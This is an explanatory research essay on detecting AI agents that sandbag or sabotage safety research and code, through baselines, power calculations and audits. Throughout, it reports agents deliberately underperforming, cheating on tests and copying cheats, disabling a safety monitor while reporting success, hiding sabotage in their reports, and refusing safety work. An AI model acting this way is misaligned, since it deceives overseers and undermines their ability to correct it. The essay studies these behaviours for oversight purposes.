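A developer can also check whether the suspect model's results fit the trend from its predecessors. Anthropic finds some reassurance in such a trend, because a sandbagging model would have to guess how good it ought to look. But some models seem to consider how good they look. In one test, Mythos Preview had several solutions with unfairly high scores and submitted a worse one to appear less suspicious.

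### Comparing safety work with other work

A model that holds back selectively should do worse on the work it is sabotaging than on other work, and the main worry is that it will sabotage safety research. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a model that hides a dangerous skill in a test from one that holds back on tasks such as security review or alignment research. Reviewers usually have no ground truth for those tasks, so individual lapses are easy to miss and the evaluator has to look at averages.

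The table gives invented results for the share of tasks that a reviewer accepts.

| Invented figures | Ordinary engineering | Safety research | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspected model | 80% | 62% | 18 points |
| Honest baseline | 76% | 66% | 10 points |

The honest model also drops by 10 points, which suggests that safety research is harder than the other work. Attributing the suspected model's whole 18-point drop to sabotage would ignore that difference in difficulty. Subtracting the honest model's drop leaves 8 points to explain. This is difference-in-differences again, with safety research in place of the months after adoption. It needs a similar assumption, that the extra difficulty would have made an honest version of the suspected model drop by the same 10 points.

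This could easily be false. Developers train models heavily on coding tasks that a computer can check, and Anthropic says it does not directly train on safety-specific tasks in this way. An honest new model's extra training might improve its ordinary engineering by 10 points and its safety research by 2. Compared with its predecessor, it would then show the 8-point excess in the table. Anthropic reports that its models have improved similarly on both kinds of task, which makes this less of a concern for them, but another developer's models might improve unevenly.

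The choice of scale can also create or remove an excess. If the suspect's success rate drops from 90% to 80% and the baseline's from 60% to 50%, both have lost 10 points. But the suspect's failure rate has doubled, while the baseline's has risen by only a quarter. Choosing a baseline that performs about as well as the suspect on ordinary work avoids most of this problem.

A better design uses the same task in both conditions and changes only its stated purpose, so the difficulty is equal. CrowdStrike did this with 50 coding tasks, adding phrases such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan" to the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

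An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that CrowdStrike picked a particularly bad case, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Each version of the prompt produced 250 programs, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with an expected 48 or so. CrowdStrike tried 121 versions, so even if none of the phrases mattered, the worst version could reach around 25% by chance. The company also reports significant effects for mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, so the bias is probably real, but the Tibet figure probably exaggerates it.

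An evaluator could test a suspected agent in the same way, by asking it to extend a piece of code and telling it that the code is part of either a system for monitoring AI agents or one for tracking a shop's stock. The agent would have to believe the description, and UK AISI's results make that doubtful. All the models in its recent tests could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked. The method also suits short tasks better than long ones, because after a few weeks of work an agent would know from the code itself what the project was for.

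### What a contrast can say about intent

A contrast that survives these checks shows that the model works less well for some purposes than for others, but not why. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests that training on political content may have taught the model to associate those groups with something bad, and that this association affected its code. Users would get worse code either way, but a developer would need a different remedy for a side effect of training than for a model that deliberately writes worse code.

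Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models work harder for outcomes they claim to prefer. They first ranked each model's preferences by having it choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then offered to fund either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if the model's text won a competition. Texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of comparisons (95% interval 48.7–53.6), so the models didn't detectably work harder for those outcomes.

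The models did write worse for causes that most people would call harmful. Those texts won only 40.5% of comparisons against texts with no cause attached, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman say this looks like sandbagging, but they chose causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so the drop may be a weaker form of refusal rather than a strategy. An evaluator who found a similar drop in safety research would have to check whether some of the tasks sounded harmful.

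Open refusals can also produce a gap between a model's results on safety work and on other work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found no sabotage by four models, but two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, often declined safety research that they described as concerning, such as work on reducing models' autonomy. Refusals should be counted separately, because an evaluator who scored each one as a failed task would find a large gap even though the models had hidden nothing.

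A contradiction between a model's private reasoning and its account of the work is better evidence of intent than any difference in quality, because an honest mistake wouldn't normally produce one. In UK AISI's tests with sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases. Where the earlier reasoning had discussed the sabotage, 65% of those continuations showed this contradiction, with the model reasoning about sabotage but presenting its work as harmless. The figure was 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. However, another model had started the sabotage, none of the tested models began sabotage unprompted, and UK AISI doesn't know why Mythos Preview behaved differently.

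A contrast proves little without such evidence. Suppose an evaluator initially gives a 1% chance that a model is sabotaging safety work. A saboteur would produce an 8-point excess 80% of the time, and an honest model would do so 20% of the time because of its training or the choice of tasks. Seeing the excess then raises the probability of sabotage to about 4%. That justifies examining the model's reasoning and individual changes more closely, but not accusing it of sabotage.

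### Why one agent's results may not hold for a group

Companies increasingly have many agents working on the same project, and agents may behave differently in a group even if they are copies of one model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents received programming problems in which one visible test required a wrong answer. They could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognised the test's input and returned that answer. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

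Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which showed whether the system had accepted each one. Ninety-four percent of the agents who saw an accepted cheat also cheated.

Cheating spread among agents even when a reviewer rejected it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record cheated too. In networks of 256 agents with unlabelled submissions, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

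A team at 94% could be made up of the same model as the single agents at 7%, with the same rule against cheating. The only difference might be one bad submission that an automatic check had let through. But to an evaluator who had taken the 7% as the honest baseline, the team would look thoroughly sabotaged.

Small differences in the instructions also affected how often agents cheated. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 runs, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

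The baseline for a team therefore has to be another team with the same number of agents, the same instructions and the same shared files. To judge one suspected member, the evaluator would replace it with an honest agent and compare the whole team's output. The suspect's teammates are a poor baseline because they may have learned to cheat from it. A suspect that cheated half the time would look only slightly worse than teammates that cheated 44% of the time, even if it had started the cheating.

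It is unclear how far these results extend to months of ordinary development. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The habit also faded between sessions. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Agents on long projects often start fresh sessions too, but they read the existing code, where earlier shortcuts may still be visible. Vaid studied cheating on tests, and it has not been tested whether agents also pick up habits such as copying functions or adding too much to long ones.

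## Finding how small a decline can be detected

Suppose an evaluator has chosen a good baseline, and the suspected agent's code ends with an erosion of 0.70 while the honest model's ends with 0.65. The agent may be worse, or the gap may be due to chance. If there were no gap, the agent could still be worse by an amount too small for the comparison to detect.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. A study with 80% power to detect a certain decline will miss it one time in five. The significance level is how often the study would falsely detect a difference between two equally good agents, and researchers usually set it at 5%.

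The smallest decline that can be reliably detected depends on the standard error, which is roughly how far luck typically moves the measured gap away from the true one. At the 5% level, a measured gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is exactly that size, the measured gap falls below this threshold half the time, so power (the chance of detecting the gap) is only 50%. To reach 80% power, the true gap must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 standard errors in total.

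### How many runs it takes

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the final scores, a measure of how much they vary between runs, and let $\delta$ be the smallest gap the evaluator wants to detect. With $n$ runs per group, the standard error of the gap is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Setting $\delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

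This is a simple case of the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for planning comparisons between AI models.

SlopCodeBench provides numbers for an illustration. Erosion grew by 0.0264 per checkpoint in the average agent's code, and its standard deviation across agent checkpoints was 0.20. An agent that degrades code 25% faster adds an extra 0.0066 at each step. There are seven steps from the first checkpoint to the eighth, so it ends about 0.046 higher, and

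$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 0.20^2}{0.0462^2} \approx 294.$$

The evaluator therefore needs about 294 runs each of the suspected agent and the honest model. Giving both agents the same projects and comparing their scores in pairs can reduce this a lot. Some projects end up with high erosion whoever writes them, and pairing cancels out that part of the variation. If the two scores in a pair have a correlation of $\rho$, the evaluator needs $n(1-\rho)$ pairs, where $n$ is the number of runs per agent needed without pairing. With $n = 294$ and $\rho = 0.8$, that is about 59 pairs.

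| How much faster the agent degrades code | Extra erosion after eight checkpoints | Runs per group | Matched pairs ($\rho$ = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.018 | 1,839 | 368 |
| 25% | 0.046 | 294 | 59 |
| 50% | 0.092 | 74 | 15 |

Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. With 20 unpaired runs per group, a large experiment if each run takes months, the evaluator would have 80% power only if the agent degraded code almost twice as fast as normal. With one project per group, the gap would have to be about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 to give the same power.

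The example assumes that erosion grows in a straight line, that every run is independent and that both agents' scores vary equally. The value of 0.8 for $\rho$ is a guess. Miller uses 0.5 in his worked examples, and at that value the evaluator would need 147 pairs.

The standard deviation is also uncertain. Orlanski and colleagues give it as "± 0.20" without a label, and it covers checkpoints from many models and problems at every stage of the work. Runs of one model on one problem may vary much less. In Sagenschneider's experiment with sixty business rules, for example, total cyclomatic complexity near the end of the ten control runs on the first framework averaged 652, with a standard deviation of only 21. By the formula above, ten runs per group would be enough to detect a difference of about 4% in that total. But this would show only that one agent does worse on that one application,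 and the result may not hold for other projects.

Cost is a smaller obstacle for short projects. At the average price per checkpoint that Orlanski and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.7, 588 runs of eight checkpoints would cost about $10,000, and 59 pairs about $2,000. Finding enough different projects is harder. Only six of the benchmark's 36 problems have eight checkpoints, so to reach 588 runs the evaluator would have to run each one 49 times per group, and those runs would not be independent.

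### Why more commits from one project add little

A project that an agent has maintained for a year may have thousands of commits, but they aren't independent data points because they share an author, a design and a history. If the agent chose an awkward data format in the first week, every later commit that touches the data will look worse because of that one decision.

A standard formula shows how little the extra commits are worth. If any two commits from the same project have a correlation of $r$, then $m$ commits contain as much information about the agent's work in general as

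$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent observations. With $r = 0.5$, 30 commits are worth 1.94 observations and 300 are worth 1.99. Even with $r = 0.1$, 300 commits are worth fewer than ten. (Commits made far apart are probably less alike than neighbouring ones, so the real loss may be smaller.)

With extra commits, the evaluator can see more precisely what happened in that project, but still can't tell whether the agent would have done the same in another project, or whether an honest agent would have had the same bad luck in this one.

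The same problem occurs in ordinary tests of language models. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating every question as independent. The test therefore provided only about a ninth as much evidence as the same number of independent questions would. The checkpoints in each run of sixty changes are successive states of one codebase, so Sagenschneider avoids this mistake by treating each run as one observation.

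Repeating the same project has limits too. In one of Miller's examples, a test with 198 questions can detect a gap of 13.2 points if each model answers every question once. Ten answers per question lower this to 7.5 points, but unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6, because the test would still have just 198 questions. An evaluator with a fixed budget usually learns more from a new project than from another run of an old one.

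### Checks where the right answer is no difference

A power calculation is only as reliable as its assumptions, so an evaluator should also test the method on cases where the true difference is known. The easiest cases are those where it is zero.

SWE-Maintain includes a check of this kind. The agent's side and the developers' side start the first task from identical code, because there are no earlier changes to build on. Pan and colleagues ran that task separately for each side. The agents did 1.8 points better on the side that would later build on their own code (95% interval 0.0 to 3.7), although the true difference was zero.

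The 5.6-point loss on later tasks is more convincing because it is about three times as large as the difference between runs from identical code, and in the opposite direction. The 2.7-point advantage for agents' own code that passed all earlier tests calls for caution, because that difference was almost as large.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did the same check on 40 versions of the models. He was measuring how training changes a model's behaviour, for example whether it seeks more resources than its task requires. Each version answered every question twice. On questions about seeking resources, the test wrongly found a difference between a version and itself in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected at a 5% significance level.

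Such a check detects only the sources of random variation that differ between the two samples. When Kaplan ran the same unmodified model on different servers, the results varied by up to 3 points, and two samples from one server would not have shown this. An evaluator who tests the honest model in March and the suspected one in June should therefore test the honest model again in June.

When nobody can rerun the work, the evaluator can shuffle the labels, as Rahman and colleagues did for Devin's code. The evaluator randomly reassigns the labels "agent" and "baseline" to the existing projects, recomputes the gap, and repeats this many times to see what gaps arise when authorship makes no difference. With four projects per group, there are 70 ways to assign the labels, so if the real assignment gives the largest gap in the suspected direction, the chance of that happening by luck would be 1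 in 70.

The evaluator has to shuffle whole projects, because shuffling single commits would treat them as independent again.

A measure can also fail because it counts something other than harm. *When Post-Anchor Metrics Fail* (2026) examined a plausible sign of technical debt, the amount of stabilising work that follows changes to a project's architecture. A controlled comparison of 308 events found no increase in this work. When people checked 100 of the events, they found that only 3 were delayed harm from an earlier decision. Without the comparison, an evaluator could have blamed an agent for routine maintenance.

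### Adding a decline of known size

A method that never found a decline would pass every check so far. The evaluator also has to show that the method can find a real one, and the best way is to create a decline and test whether the method detects it.

Kaplan trained copies of a model on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. With the model's step-by-step reasoning switched off, the share of acceptable answers to questions about seeking resources fell by 5 percentage points when a quarter of the training answers were harmful, by 30 when three-quarters were, and by 43 when all were.

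When reasoning was switched on, the model looked normal even though three-quarters of the answers it had learned from were harmful. The test had enough power to reliably detect a drop of about 3 points in that setting, but the change didn't appear in the answers. Planting a change can expose a blind spot like this that a power calculation would not reveal.

For code, the nearest equivalent is *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*. In three of its six pairs of repositories, AI agents made a clean repository worse in ordinary ways, such as copying logic, adding dead code and merging small functions into large ones. The aim was to imitate a team that had grown careless, not a saboteur. The agents reran the tests after each round and rejected any change that broke them. In one repository, the number of rule violations per thousand lines rose from 0.73 to 20.66. (In the other three pairs,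 agents cleaned up a messy repository instead.)

Claude Code then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. Its pass rate didn't detectably change, so an evaluator who measured only success would have missed the damage. But on the cleaner versions it used 7–8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Six of the tasks were in places where the two versions were identical, so they served as controls.

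The researchers dropped the 9.7% of runs that were more than 50% away from the median for their task. This reduces noise, but it may have removed runs in which the agent got badly lost in messy code. Both researchers work at SonarSource, whose product they used to define cleanliness.

The damage in that experiment was also complete before the first task began. *SmellBench* (2026) similarly has an agent insert a named flaw into clean code to test whether other agents can repair it. No published study appears to have made many acceptable changes that add up to a decline of known size, then checked whether a measure could recover it.

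Researchers could run such a study by having an honest agent extend a program over many checkpoints and replacing a random 0%, 10%, 20% or 40% of its changes with versions that pass the same tests but take a shortcut. Evaluators would then try to rank the resulting programs without knowing which had which share of shortcuts. The main difficulty is that the researchers would know how many shortcuts they had planted but not how much harm those shortcuts did. They would have to measure the harm with downstream tasks, and those measurements have errors too.

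### An audit that caught open saboteurs

Anthropic has tested whether its audits can find a model that sabotages the company. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), researchers told a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, removed that instruction from the resulting transcripts, and trained new models on the edited transcripts, producing three saboteurs. They used two benign models for comparison. An automated agent tested all five, and a human auditor, who didn't know which models were saboteurs, had two hours to study the results.

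The auditor identified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a user asked a model to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing. The model emptied the lists of warning signs the monitor searched for, then reported that it had solved the problem.

This shows that the audit can catch a model that makes little effort to hide, though even that conclusion rests on only three saboteurs. An audit that caught such models 37% of the time would still catch all three about one time in twenty.

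The result does not show how subtle sabotage must be for the audit to miss it. The auditor succeeded by finding individual transcripts that no honest mistake could explain, and a model that only made slightly worse choices would leave none. Detecting that model would require comparing average performance, which the audit did badly. The automated agent alone found only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had average scores no worse than those of the benign models, because a few damning transcripts barely changed the average and the benign models sometimes misbehaved too.

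Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtle sandbagging might require comparing averages in this way, and that their automated agents have not done so effectively. To find the smallest decline the auditor can detect, they would need to test a series of saboteurs, each doing less damage per task than the last, until the auditor could no longer tell them from the benign models.

### Why most alarms can be false

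Even a fairly accurate test will raise mostly false alarms if sabotage is rare. Suppose 1% of models sabotage their work, and a test catches 80% of those but also flags 10% of honest models. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Sabotaging | Honest | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 891 | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 8 of the 107 alarms (about 7.5%) are correct. The test is still useful, because an alarm raises the probability of sabotage from 1% to 7.5%, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.2%. But a company that shut down every model the test flagged would shut down about twelve honest ones for each saboteur.

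The 1% would usually be a judgement about a single model, because copies of the same model probably share any hidden goal. A company that runs 1,000 copies shouldn't expect ten of them to be saboteurs.

A second test with the same accuracy would raise the share of correct alarms to 39%, provided it made its mistakes independently. Repeating the same comparison wouldn't achieve this. If the first test flagged an honest agent because the agent had been given the hardest modules, a second test on those modules would probably flag it again. A badly matched baseline like this can also make a test with a 5% significance level flag 10% of honest models, because that level allows only for chance.

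Frequent testing increases false alarms. An evaluator who runs twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for a similar problem when it compares many models at once.

An evaluator can also use a stricter significance level, but this takes more data. In the erosion example, reducing the level from 5% to 1% raises the number of runs per group from 294 to 438. Someone more worried about missing a saboteur could instead raise the power from 80% to 95%, which takes 487 runs per group. Doing both takes 668. The extra runs would not prevent alarms caused by a bad baseline.

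## Judging whether a research programme was led astray

A company that suspects an agent of degrading its code can at least run the code. Suppose instead that the agent spent a year looking for a cheaper way to train reliable models, tried 20 directions, dropped 19 and reported one modest success. $D$ is defined as before, with $Q$ now standing for what the programme achieved, but both terms are much harder to estimate.

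Research has no test suite like the ones developers write for software, because writing a test requires knowing what the program should do, and researchers run an experiment when they don't yet know the result.

Most research directions fail even when the researcher is honest. Suppose an honest researcher succeeds in one direction out of 10, and a saboteur in one out of 20. Over 20 directions, the honest researcher would have at most one success 39% of the time, and the saboteur would have two or more 26% of the time. To tell these success rates apart with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 430 directions from each, far more than most programmes try.

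It can also take years to tell whether a research result is useful. A method that seems useless this year may matter in three years, when someone finds a use for it. Abandoned directions are hard to judge too. If the agent dropped a promising direction after a week, its files contain only that week's disappointing results, and someone would have to do another month of work to find out what continuing would have produced.

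### Wrong results, slow paths and poor questions

A programme can reach a wrong result, take a slow or wasteful path to a right one, or choose a poor question. A simple model shows why these failures need separate measures. Let $N$ be the number of questions the programme has answered by time $T$. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer to question $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $v_i$ be the value of a right answer. Then

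$$Q(T) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i v_i.$$

The table compares four invented programmes that had the same budget.

| Programme | Questions answered | Right answers | Value of each | $Q$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 10 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong results | 10 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Slow path | 5 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Poor questions | 10 | 10 | 3 | 30 |

Each failure halves $Q$. An evaluator who only checked whether the answers were right would catch the wrong results and miss the other two failures. One who only counted answers would catch the slow path. The programme with poor questions would pass both checks. (Scoring a wrong answer as 0 is generous, because other people may build on it and lose more than if they had had no answer.)

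These failures are easiest to tell apart in mathematics. A proof assistant such as Lean is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the proof passes, the theorem is true, regardless of who wrote the proof or what they intended. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question, but that is much less work than checking the proof.

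The check doesn't show whether anyone needed the theorem. An agent assigned to work on a conjecture could prove a thousand lemmas that don't help resolve it, and all of them would pass. The check also doesn't show how much time the agent wasted.

### Measures that an author can satisfy without doing good research

The closest thing to a proof check for experimental work is the replication rate, the share of results that another team can reproduce. Rerunning the same code isn't enough, because it will repeat any mistakes the code contains. Even when replications are careful, judging a programme by this rate rewards caution, since a programme that reports only obvious results will have a near-perfect rate.

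Replication also tends to focus on positive results. If an agent wrongly concludes that a method doesn't work, the team moves on, and nobody has much reason to repeat the experiment. In the programme with 20 directions, a replication team would probably check the one success, although most of the damage could be among the 19 directions the agent dropped.

The average time and computing power spent per settled question is a natural but flawed measure of whether a programme took a slow path, because hard questions take more of both and an agent can lower the average by declaring questions settled too early. The number of experiments is a worse measure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August. The rise coincided with wider use of the company's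 coding agent, Codex, and with more available computing power. It could mean faster progress, or that researchers now run experiments they would once have decided against.

Another option is to ask experts to predict each result before the experiment. If experts usually predict honest results correctly, many surprises from one agent would justify a closer look. But if they are right 70% of the time, an honest agent would still produce five or more surprises in 10 experiments about 15% of the time, so five surprises would be weak evidence of a problem. Surprises are also part of the reason for doing research, and this measure would not flag an agent that only confirmed what experts already believed.

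Citations at least reflect what other researchers found useful, but they take years to accumulate and depend heavily on how many people work on a topic. A famous mistake can be cited many times, and research that a company keeps private isn't cited at all.

An evaluator who doesn't want to wait can test the agent on old questions that researchers have since answered. The evaluator gives the agent only what people knew at the time and checks whether it picks the direction that later worked. This is one of the few ways to test the choice of question against a known outcome, but the model may have read the answer during training, so a good choice could come from memory instead of judgement. Questions answered after the model's training avoid this problem, but people have had little time to learn which of those answers mattered.

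### How well experts recognise good research early

Expert ratings can cover all three failures and don't take years, so evaluators tend to rely on them. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested whether ratings of a research idea predict ratings of the finished project. It used ideas about prompting language models that experts had scored in an earlier study. Human researchers had written some, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the others.

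Si and colleagues then assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out and writing short papers. A new group of 58 reviewers scored the results from 1 to 10 without knowing where the ideas had come from.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
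| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures at first and lower at the end. Their scores fell significantly more, but with only 43 projects, the final differences were not significant. Treating all 181 reviews as independent makes the human ideas score significantly higher on three of the four measures, but this is the same mistake as counting every commit from one codebase as a separate observation.

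The scores seem to have fallen because reviewers of a proposal tend to assume that the method will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see whether it did. Reviewers of the finished projects also found missing comparisons and badly chosen metrics that nobody had noticed in the proposals. Feasibility played a smaller part. One reviewer was impressed by an AI idea that included testing outputs on native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used an AI judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer listed that as a weakness. Researchers replaced the human evaluation in six AI ideas this way, but excluding those ideas from the analysis didn't change the conclusions.

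For an evaluator, the most worrying result is that the two sets of scores were only weakly related. The correlation between overall scores before and after was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement, it was −0.32 among the AI ideas, so those that reviewers first found most exciting tended to score lower on excitement afterwards.

These figures are very uncertain. With 19 human ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.3 to +0.6, so experts may have moderately good foresight that the study was too small to detect. The ideas also came from one narrow area, and Si and colleagues measured success after about three months, while a result can take years to prove useful.

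Noise in the reviews would weaken the correlation too, even if reviewers were good judges on average. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues measured this noise at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). In 2021 they gave a random 10% of submissions to two separate committees without telling either one. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

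One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The conference had run the same experiment in 2014 with almost the same result. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) compares the 2014 committees with committees that accept a quarter of papers at random. A random committee would accept 25% of the papers another had accepted, while the real committees accepted 50%.

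The two committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, they picked 29 and 25 papers to highlight with talks, and only 3 papers were on both lists. If most of a programme's value comes from a few results, identifying the best work is the judgement an evaluator needs most.

When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed with one another about a third of the time, so careless reviewing can't be the whole explanation.

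Some of the noise would average out over many projects. The correlation between the two committees' average final scores was 0.59. If the remaining variation in scores is independent noise, an evaluator comparing two groups of projects needs about 1.7 times as many projects as they would with perfect ratings. But averaging doesn't help if all reviewers share a blind spot, and agreement between reviewers doesn't prove they are right about a result's later value.

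AI reviewers are cheaper, but they may be weakest where the other measures are also weak. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work finding that language models' reviews focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with experts' reviews. Such a reviewer would be more useful for finding wrong results than for noticing poor questions.

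### How evaluators grade agents' research now

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, avoided having to judge the work's later value by grading it against an employer's standard. The tasks came from the employer's own work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Graders marked the results by hand, using the criteria they would apply to an employee.

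None of the six models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined benchmark index. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let an agent grade its own work.

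In an earlier round of the same tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The agents could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into workable experiments. The best average in that round was 65%, and Hong and colleagues stress that this is still a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

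OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead estimates how often agents finish the tasks that the company's researchers give them. By its estimate, agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

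These gains are large, but some may come from a change in what people delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself gives this warning. If researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, in equal amounts, agents would complete 52% of the tasks at the success rates above. If monitoring then grew to 80% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise to 68% with no improvement in either kind of work. A similar shift could hide a real decline, so anyone tracking an agent over months should compare the same kinds of task each time.

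A completion rate also counts a finished task as a success whether or not it was worth doing. People at OpenAI still make most of the decisions about which tasks are worth doing. Pretraining researchers credited people with all the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though for GPT-6.2 Astra they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. Even when people choose the questions, an agent can influence what they choose next through the results it reports. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

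Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University looked for such mistakes in longer pieces of research. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that nine AI systems each worked on 15 open scientific problems, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Of the 135 papers they produced, 114 failed a scientific integrity check. In most cases the systems described work they hadn't done, and some gave figures that contradicted their own logs. In 21 cases, the system narrowed the problem without saying so.

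GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine systems, also did the checking. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers, more than it passed from any other system, so it may have favoured its own papers. Scientists agreed with its judgements about scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. The failure rates are therefore rough, but agents that nobody suspects of sabotage often seem to give false accounts of their work.

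AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes a test that gave agents more freedom. The researchers chose two unpublished AI papers and asked each paper's authors to write down its main research questions. The researchers then gave agents these questions, along with computing power, thousands of dollars of model use and six days. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

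The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon dropped them because of results on poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. Many of the problems that the human reviewers raised had already appeared in the agents' own automated reviews, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to what they already had.

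### Ordinary weaknesses that look like sabotage

The agent drops promising directions early on weak evidence, reports setup errors as findings, and writes up the work as more complete than it was. Most of this would suit someone trying to hold back a research programme, but an honest agent can do all of it because its training rewarded answers that look finished, or because it is bad at judging when a negative result means something.

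So these behaviours are poor evidence of sabotage, even when they do serious harm. In the Carnegie Mellon test, 84% of the papers failed the integrity check. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent is a saboteur, and assumes that a saboteur's paper would always fail. If honest agents' papers fail 84% of the time, a failed paper raises that probability only to 1.2%. If they fail at GPT-6 Astra's self-assessed failure rate of 4 papers in 15, it raises the probability to about 3.6%. As honest models improve and fail less often, each failure by a suspected model becomes stronger evidence of sabotage.

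Ordinary agents also write reports that contradict their own logs, so such a contradiction is much weaker evidence of intent than a report that hides sabotage the agent discussed in its private reasoning.

Reading more of the record may not help much. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), human auditors with full records did little better than chance at telling corrupted safety research from honest research. Their AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

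### A second honest run of the same question

The strongest available baseline is a second attempt at the same question by an honest researcher or model. The second attempt starts with the same knowledge and budget, without access to the suspected agent's work. The evaluator can then compare the two answers and how much of the budget each attempt used. If the agent dropped a direction after a week, the second attempt may pursue it further and show what the agent would have found.

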